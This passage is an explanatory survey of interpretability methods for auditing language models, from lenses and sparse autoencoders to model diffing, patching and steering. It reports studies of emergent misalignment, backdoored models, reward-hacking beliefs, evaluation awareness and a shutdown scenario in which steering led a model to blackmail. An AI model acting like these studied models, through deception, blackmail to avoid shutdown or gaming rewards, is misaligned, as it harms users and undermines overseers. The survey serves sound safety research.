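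J_ℓ = average of ∂x_final,t′ / ∂x_ℓ,t

They then inserted the averaged Jacobian, J_ℓ, into the old formula, giving softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ x_ℓ)). A Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects how that prompt happens to use a concept. Averaging over many prompts keeps what they have in common, which is the activation's general tendency to make the model say a particular word, now or later.

In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Such words may give an auditor information about the computation that is missing from the text.

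Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token and that its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) reports that computing the Jacobians differently gives clearer results in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which includes that change, as an early result. It also sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version.

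Outside evidence on the Jacobian lens is mixed. In the attempt on GPT-2, the lens did worse than the logit lens, but it was fitted on far fewer text sequences than in the original work. Nanda's commentary on the original work includes an independent replication of some of the original findings on an open-weight model. Computation is unlikely to be an obstacle. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* estimates that running the lens while a model writes adds almost no computation if it tracks only a small set of words.

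### Sparse autoencoders

A lens can only return words from the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list of features instead. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activation:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)  and  x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of features, each multiplied by its strength. For a message from a retired customer, x̂ might be roughly 3 × "retirement" plus 2 × "savings" plus a few other features.

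In a common version, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength. Without such a penalty, the SAE could reconstruct the activation from an arbitrary mixture of meaningless features. The dictionaries are large, and those that Smith and colleagues trained for one layer of Gemma 2 9B had about 131,000 features. Most of the computation goes into training, and reading features afterwards takes little.

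The features have no names, so researchers usually have a language model label them. They give the model passages on which a feature is strongly active, weakly active and inactive, and it writes a description. To test the description, a model uses it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new passages. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values. Smith and colleagues warn against simply averaging these scores over all features, because an SAE could score well with thousands of easily described features that are rarely active, even if a few unintelligible ones accounted for most of the activity. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

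A label based on the inputs that activate a feature may also miss the feature's effect on the output. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) examines both the inputs and the effect, and still describes characterising features reliably as challenging.

SAEs can also miss features or invent them, even when their reconstructions are good. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

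The best-known evidence against SAEs comes from the DeepMind work on harmful requests. Smith and colleagues found that no single SAE feature could fit the training data. A classifier built from about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than an ordinary probe on new prompts. The researchers had expected it to cope better with new jailbreaks, because it would have less room to learn accidental patterns. Further training the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap with the probe. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation also lost 0.04 to 0.05 of AUROC on the new prompts, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

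The team does not know whether SAEs are not good enough yet or whether harmful intent does not reduce to a few simple concepts, but it made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) similarly found that adding SAEs to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. Anthropic is still developing SAEs, and *Circuits Updates* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes a new version that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation.

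These comparisons are a good reason to use a probe for any property the auditor can name, but they don't settle whether SAEs are useful to an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for. The DeepMind team noticed the problem with question marks in its data by looking at SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could detect such problems too, so even this advantage may be small.

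### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) also compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is ordinary text instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation x and writes a short description z. A second, the reconstructor, receives only z and produces an activation x̂. Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one x comes from. They are trained to minimise the average of ‖x − x̂‖².

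The verbaliser and reconstructor start as copies of the model and are trained in two stages. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the guesses. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the ones that lead to small reconstruction errors. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from these descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from the way it wrote at the start.

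The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

which is 0 if the description is useless and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The first stage gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the second raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote the next one, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, so the description had picked up something that influenced the answer.

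The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. Reading each activation then requires generating about 500 tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to read every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

In return, an auditor gets a description without having to ask a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this makes it stronger evidence than an oracle's answer, because a question can suggest its own answer. When they asked one of their oracles about a response on bypassing electronic locks, its answer was an invented, unrelated explanation about a brand name being easy to remember. If an NLA's description mentions a customer's age, a question can't have suggested it.

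### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

NLA training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, even if they are false. Suppose the verbaliser always writes that the text is about a fishing village in Portugal when a customer is over 64. The reconstructor can learn that "fishing village" means an older customer and return the right activation, so the error would be small even though the description is false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence may contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does.

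Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested this almost directly. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another whose initial examples were deliberately false. In one example, Claude had written that a textile craft from Latin America came from Portuguese fishing villages. After training, the two NLAs had nearly the same reconstruction error, with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.70 for the normal one and 0.68 for the other. But a judge rated 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims as plausible, and only 0.7% of the other's.

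One reason may be that reconstruction depends mostly on a few true details. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. More encouragingly, when Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial example, training removed it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes conveys nothing about the activation.

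Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of the claims, even though the reconstructions as a whole were good. The test misses many claims that matter, so 2% is a lower bound. Still, the general theme of a description seems to contribute far more to the reconstruction than its specific facts.

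In a second experiment, Dingeto used artificial stories whose contents he knew exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed what he calls private codes, false statements on which the reconstruction depended. When he replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of coded statements that affected the result fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements still affected it.

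Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also looked for hidden codes and found little sign of them. When they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the NLAs do not hide information in word choice or order. But these tests would not reveal the fishing village, because a false statement is still false in French and just as useful to the original reconstructor. A separately trained reconstructor is a better test for such statements.

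The objective can also fail to reward true information. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example with four equally likely activations that point north, south, east and west. If the activation points east, the description "east or west" is true and rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, as do all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess and expected error stay the same. They propose Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise using the description, so that knowing "east or west" helps. In their tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

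### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured invented detail by running their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and having another model check each claim in its descriptions against that text. According to Zhang and Turner's summary, 64% of claims about the theme were right, compared with 28% about named people or things and 24% about details. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

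Results for the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models are worse. Lek and colleagues found that between 76 and 93% of the NLAs' assertions had no support in the text or contradicted it. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names. The descriptions were still informative, since a model given only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

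It is unclear whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models and found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. In Zhang and Turner's normal run, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. The later studies used much smaller models, which may explain the difference, but none of these results suggests that more training of the same kind will solve the problem.

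All these figures concern claims about the text, because those can be checked. An auditor cares more about claims about the model's reasoning, whose error rate is unknown. That rate could be lower than the figures suggest. The description mentioned the rabbit when the text did not, so a strict comparison with the text might have counted it as an invention. The rate could also be higher, since training does not check such claims against the truth.

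Fraser-Taliente and colleagues approached this indirectly by studying evaluation awareness. They could not observe whether Claude Opus 4.6 took a conversation for a test, but they could make it more or less likely to do so, for example by rewriting test questions to sound like real requests. Signs of awareness in the descriptions changed in the direction they had predicted, or at least did not move in the opposite direction. This supports using NLAs to compare situations, though the researchers caution against treating the percentages as measures of what the model believes.

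They also advise readers to trust themes more than details, and to give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, because such claims were more often true. Deleting a claim to see whether the reconstruction gets worse is only a weak check. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more on average, but the results for individual claims were noisy.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce the errors directly. For the last 50 steps of training, they rewarded claims that a judge could verify and penalised false ones, which substantially improved accuracy. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which also reduces errors but makes the descriptions less useful. Some abilities useful in audits peaked early in training. After the first 100 steps,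 descriptions became less informative about how a model had solved a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving.

Their work also contains some of the best evidence that NLAs can be worth using. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. The activations evidently held information that was missing from the model's direct answers. The advantage may shrink as models improve, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. Tests of whether NLAs help predict a model's behavior have also been discouraging.

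The bank can sensibly use an NLA as a source of suspicions. If descriptions of the chatbot's activations kept mentioning a retired customer who needs reassurance, the auditor might suspect that the chatbot treats customers differently by age, which ordinary testing might never have suggested. They could then train a probe for age, or send the chatbot the same savings plan from a customer of 34 and a customer of 71.

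| Tool | What the auditor must supply | What it returns | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A named property and labelled examples | A score for that property | Learns accidental patterns in the examples; goes out of date; does not show that the model uses the information |
| Activation oracle | A question, and an oracle trained for the model | An answer in words | Guesses confidently; may work from the reconstructed text; is sensitive to wording |
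| Logit lens | Nothing beyond the model's weights | A ranked list of tokens | Often unreadable in early layers; limited to single tokens |
| Jacobian lens | A set of ordinary prompts to fit it | A ranked list of tokens the model is disposed to say | Noisy in the first third of the model; limited to single tokens |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large set of activations for training, and labels for the features afterwards | A short list of active features | Misses features and loses information; labels may not fit |
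| Natural language autoencoder | Initial example descriptions and a lot of computation | A paragraph about the activation | Invents details; a false description can still give a good reconstruction |

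## Comparing a model before and after training

Even with these tools, an auditor has to work out which of the many things a model represents deserve attention. Comparing the model with an earlier version makes this easier. Suppose the bank made its chatbot by fine-tuning an open model (training it further) on transcripts of its human advisers talking to customers. The auditor can then focus on what that training changed.

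Researchers call this comparison model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for security flaws, and model diffing to reading only the 50 lines changed in an update. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training, so its effects should be easier to understand. According to *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models*, many worrying behaviours, including sycophancy, emerge during fine-tuning.

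### Averaging the difference in activations

The simplest procedure uses text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages from a general text collection through both versions of a model. They recorded the residual stream h at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each passage. For each position j, they subtracted one version's activation from the other's and averaged over all the passages:

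δ_j = average of (h_after,j − h_before,j)

The difference between the two models on any one passage partly reflects that passage. Averaging the differences across passages removes most of this effect and keeps what training added regardless of the input. For example, if the differences for two passages were (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average would be (2, 0).

The auditor can then decode δ_j into words. The logit lens does this directly, but Minder and colleagues got better results from Patchscope. This method uses a prompt that repeats each word after an arrow, so the model tends to repeat the next word too. The researchers replaced the activation at the last token with a multiple of δ_j and recorded which words the model predicted. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

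The other option is to steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ_j to its activations while it answers ordinary questions. One model was fine-tuned on examples of risky financial advice. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model instead wrote that "high-growth stocks help you earn big".

Minder and colleagues tested the procedure on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, most of them trained on something narrow, such as false facts about baking or bad medical advice. They gave the decoded words and steered answers to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. The agent identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the two versions did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. This standard was lenient, since naming the topic was enough for the false facts. Under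 a stricter standard that required specific details, the rates were 30% and 1%.

Researchers can also compare the fine-tuned model with an even earlier version, from before its chat training. In a test on ten of these models, the agent did about as well with this comparison, although the difference then included everything the model had learned in chat training.

### Why the trace appears, and when it fades

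Training a model on cake recipes also changes how it processes the first words of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can predict them better by representing cakes all the time, and nothing in the training discourages it from doing so on other text.

To test this, they ran both versions side by side and reset the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of δ to their earlier values. With u as δ divided by its length, the new activation is

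h′ = h_after + (u·h_before − u·h_after) u

Resetting activations along these directions made all three tested models worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data. Two of them also became better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The result for the third was unclear, because resetting its activations along other directions was disruptive too.

The account also implies that more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it does. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and mixed in ordinary web text. As few as 4,000 passages of web text weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 no agent scored above 2 out of 5 on average. One model also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the weakening in its case. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. This is also a problem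 for benchmarks, because researchers usually use narrow training to plant behaviours. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that more realistic training often makes these behaviours harder to identify.

For the bank, the average difference would probably point to savings advice, because all the transcripts contain it, but the auditor already knows that. Compliments to customers over 64 appear in only some transcripts, so they would leave a much fainter trace, if any.

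A later method, described in *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, including Minder, 2026), works better with mixed data. It compares the scores that the two versions of the model give to each possible next token. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. This found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated data as fine-tuning data. The method also requires only grey-box access.

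Kocher and colleagues tried it on an open copy of the model from Anthropic's March 2025 audit, which had learned 52 false beliefs about what the scoring system rewards. The tokens that rose most often included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the beliefs. They matched tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, but they already had the list. For example, they matched "Tech" to the belief that the scoring system rewards answers urging users to keep up with technology. An auditor without the list could hardly have guessed that belief from the word alone.

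The results also depend on the choice of text. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. The bank's auditor would therefore benefit from using real customers' messages, including many from older customers, as well as web pages.

### Differences that are not flaws

The auditor can also compare the weights themselves. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtracted the earlier weight matrices from the later ones. They then found the directions in which the changes write most strongly to the residual stream and decoded them with the J++ lens. They tested this on models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the hidden behaviour was among the first ten decoded tokens, although here too the researchers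 knew which words to look for.

No single method found all the backdoors that were designed to evade detection. Comparing activations and outputs failed in some cases, and comparing weights failed in others. An auditor who suspects concealment should use more than one method.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. One method ranked the trigger highly only because it appeared often in the training data. A difference between versions is evidence that training changed something, but the change may be harmless. If the bank suspected the compliments, it could train a control on the same transcripts with the compliments removed and see which differences remained.

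### Persona features in emergent misalignment

Some changes are much broader than the training data suggests. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

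To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations from before any of this fine-tuning. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features to see which affected its behaviour. This left ten that strongly controlled misalignment while keeping the answers coherent, and the researchers looked at the texts that activated them.

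The feature with the strongest effect, number 10 in the ranking, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

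Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to represent many kinds of character from its original training text. Representing a malicious character makes bad car advice easier to predict, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens that character, along with its other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

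The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad data, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, while the models still scored 0% on their misalignment test. The test detected misalignment only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the same test but behaved more deceptively than before on other tests.

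An auditor who looked only for features that had strengthened would have missed part of the change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that had weakened. The feature that weakened most is normally active at the start of a chatbot's answer, and restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the fine-tuned models.

This is some of the best evidence that comparing versions can explain a change in behaviour, but the researchers acknowledge that they had an easy case. They knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that produced it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but an auditor would have had to pick them out without a test for the behaviour.

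The features that change most are also not necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) compared good and bad answers from a single model and estimated how much each feature contributed to the bad ones. The 100 features ranked highest by this method included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 that differed most between versions. They expect comparing versions to work even less well after broader training, which changes many unrelated features at once.

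### Comparing only the outputs

A language model can also read both versions' answers and describe how they differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected both versions' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences for each prompt, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". The researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, measuring how often each one applied and how often it correctly distinguished the two versions' answers.

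Using a language model to generate hypotheses about what changed worked about as well as using a sparse autoencoder, and the language model's hypotheses were easier to use. In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported an increase in tables, while the sparse autoencoder method reported an increase in vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that form tables in Markdown. Both were right, as the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

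The result does not show that activations are unnecessary, because neither method had access to the activations of the models being compared. The rival method's sparse autoencoder belonged to a separate model that read the two versions' answers. Minder and colleagues did test whether access to activations helps, and it helped a great deal, but they used narrowly trained models, in which the trace is unusually strong. It is still unclear how much activations add for an ordinary product update.

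Kempf and colleagues also report a failure relevant to the bank. They examined a version of Gemma trained to assume that its user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption. Both showed that the answers had become shorter and worse, which was true but a side effect of the training. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit the assumption, and even then the model rarely revealed it.

Letting an agent choose its own prompts may not solve this. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent questioned two models over up to ten rounds. It rarely reported differences between identical models, and it was better than an agent with access to only one model at finding subtle changes, such as answers that were 10% longer. But it too missed the assumption about women, and instead reported shorter answers with less formatting. The researchers attribute this to the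 test model, which differed from the original in many other, more obvious ways. The bank's chatbot would probably have the same problem, since training on advisers' transcripts would change the tone, length and vocabulary of its answers.

An auditor can make a rare behaviour more common by exaggerating the difference between the two versions' token scores as the model writes, a method from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Kocher and colleagues point out that too much exaggeration makes the text incoherent, possibly before the behaviour appears.

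### What the earlier version already contained

Comparing the two versions can reveal only what training changed. If the open model already praised older customers more, and the bank's training left this unchanged, no comparison of weights, activations or answers would reveal it.

Emergent misalignment shows that a model can already contain a harmful persona before the fine-tuning that brings it out. Fine-tuning strengthened the toxic persona feature, but the sparse autoencoder had learned it from activations recorded before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise extracted the relevant directions before training any misaligned model. If two earlier versions both contained a dormant persona of this kind, an auditor comparing them would have had no reason to notice it.

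An auditor can also compare a model with one from another developer. Anthropic's diff tool does this by learning one set of features that the two models share and a separate set for each. It found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controlled censorship in line with the Chinese Communist Party and was absent from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Suppressing this feature let Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Such comparisons can flag thousands of features, few of which matter, and they miss any flaw that both models have.

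Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, hoped that developers could review a new model's safety by checking how it differed from one already in use. That works only if the older model was safe, because every later comparison would miss a flaw in the first release. The bank's auditor should therefore send the paired savings plans to the open model as well. If that model also praises the 71-year-old's plan more than the 34-year-old's, retraining the chatbot on better transcripts may not be enough to stop the flattery.

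## Intervening on activations to test a causal claim

Suppose the bank's auditor has found a direction in the chatbot's activations that tracks the customer's age. The direction is a plausible cause of the flattery, but a model computes many things that have no effect on a particular answer. For example, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that looked almost the same. Both responded to text about green and promoted green-related words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature mattered only when the question asked for green's hex value, the code for the colour on web pages.

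They also tested whether a good description of a feature could replace the experiment. Claude Opus 4.7 received descriptions of three to five similar features and ranked them by how likely each was to affect a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw which later features each one feeds into. Neither score is good enough for an audit, so the auditor has to change the activation and see whether the answer changes.

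### Removing and copying activations

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest version replaces the component's output with zeros, and a gentler one replaces it with the component's average output over many ordinary inputs. To remove only a direction v of length 1 from an activation x, the auditor computes x′ = x − (v·x)v, which leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Removing a whole component is an imprecise test because the component may do several jobs. An MLP that registers the customer's age may also register that the message is in English and asks about savings, and losing any of this information could change the chatbot's answer. Activation patching is more precise because it copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on a nearly identical one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example "The Colosseum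 is in". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the original sentence locates those that deal with the language.

For the bank, the auditor could write two messages that differ only in the customer's age, 71 or 34. The measure could be the score the chatbot gives to "excellent" as the next word, minus the score it gives to "risky". Suppose this gap is 4 for the customer of 71 (the clean run, which shows the behaviour) and −1 for the customer of 34 (the altered run). The auditor saves one component's activation from the clean run, repeats the altered run with that activation copied in, and gets a gap of 3. The share of the effect restored is

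(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 80%

If copying a component restores 80% of an effect, that does not mean the component computed 80% of it, because a late component may simply pass on what earlier ones computed. Copying the whole last layer, for example, would always restore 100%. The shares restored by different components can therefore add up to far more than 100%.

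Patching in this direction tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Copying the component's activation from the run for the customer of 34 into the run for the customer of 71 tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the praise requires two components together, restoring either one alone does nothing, but disrupting either one stops the praise. If each component can produce the praise by itself, restoring either one works, but disrupting only one changes nothing, so an auditor who disrupted components one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes to the praise.

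Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure a patch's effect as a difference between two scores, like the one above, because components add to scores roughly linearly. Probabilities are less reliable, since the same addition to a score can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. But the difference also grows if a patch merely damages the model and lowers its score for "risky", so the auditor should check each score separately.

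### Faster approximations

Patching needs a new run for every component tested. In a model with 40 layers and a message of 50 tokens, testing every MLP at every token takes 2,000 runs for a single pair of messages. Attribution patching estimates all the results from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how each number affects the output. For each component, the estimate is

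estimated effect = (a_clean − a_altered) · g

where a is the component's activation and g is the gradient, the rate at which the gap changes as each entry of the activation changes. If the two activations differ by (2, −1) and the gradient is (1.5, 0.5), the estimate is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. It would be exact if the rest of the network were linear. Since it isn't, a real patch might change the gap by 4, or not at all.

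The errors can be large. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the model has to supply "Mary". For the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the estimates were useless. The paper's own method, relevance patching, replaces g with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that works backwards from the output and divides the credit among components by fixed rules. For example, it treats the attention shares and the rescaling factors as constants, which removes much of the noise in the gradient. The correlation rose to 0.956 with about the same amount of computation.

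Relevance patching also did better than attribution patching on the other models tested, though none had more than about 7 billion parameters. An auditor can use relevance patching to shortlist components, then run real patches on the ones that matter for the report.

### Circuit tracing and its unexplained remainder

Patching shows that a component matters, but not what it computes or which components it works with. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, tries to map the steps between a prompt and the next token. It replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of rebuilding an activation, the transcoder predicts what each MLP will output. Its features at layer k read the residual stream there and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

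ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ f_1 + W_2→ℓ f_2 + … + W_ℓ→ℓ f_ℓ

Here f_k lists the strengths of the features at layer k, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ. Replacing the model's MLP outputs with these predictions gives the replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts.

To study one prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's error, y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ, and hold the attention shares at their original values, so that the outputs exactly match the original model's. In the resulting graph, each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another or to the answer. The corrections appear as error nodes, which influence later features but are themselves unexplained. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error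 nodes.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers check it by intervening on the original model. In a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, much as the graph implied. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature on the later one. Predictions were fairly accurate one layer after an intervention but much less accurate many layers later.

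Circuit tracing leaves gaps that matter to an auditor. When the researchers traced why the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which mark computation the method could not explain. Audits often concern unusual inputs like this one. The method also does not explain why attention moves information from one token to another. For a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because B was marked as correct, but not how the model had worked that out. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) lists circuit tracing with attention among its releases. Until such tools have a track record on known cases, an auditor should treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test by patching.

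### Steering a model during an audit

Steering adds a direction to the activations throughout an answer, so it suits behaviours that unfold over many sentences better than patching does. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated way to find such directions. Given a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy, a language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage it, along with questions likely to bring it out. The researchers average the activations from answers given under each kind of instruction and subtract one average from the other. Adding the resulting direction made two open models more sycophantic, more malicious or more prone to invent facts, depending on the trait. The bank's auditor could build a sycophancy direction this way without having seen the chatbot flatter anyone.

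Steering can also show what a model might do in a state that a test fails to produce. Goel and colleagues used a scenario in which an AI assistant that is about to be shut down can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the test and refuses. The researchers strengthened several features related to desperation, and one of them led the model to blackmail. Its connections suggested acting on desperation, while the other features seemed to concern only discussing it. The result links that feature to the behaviour, but does not show how often the model would reach such a state without steering.

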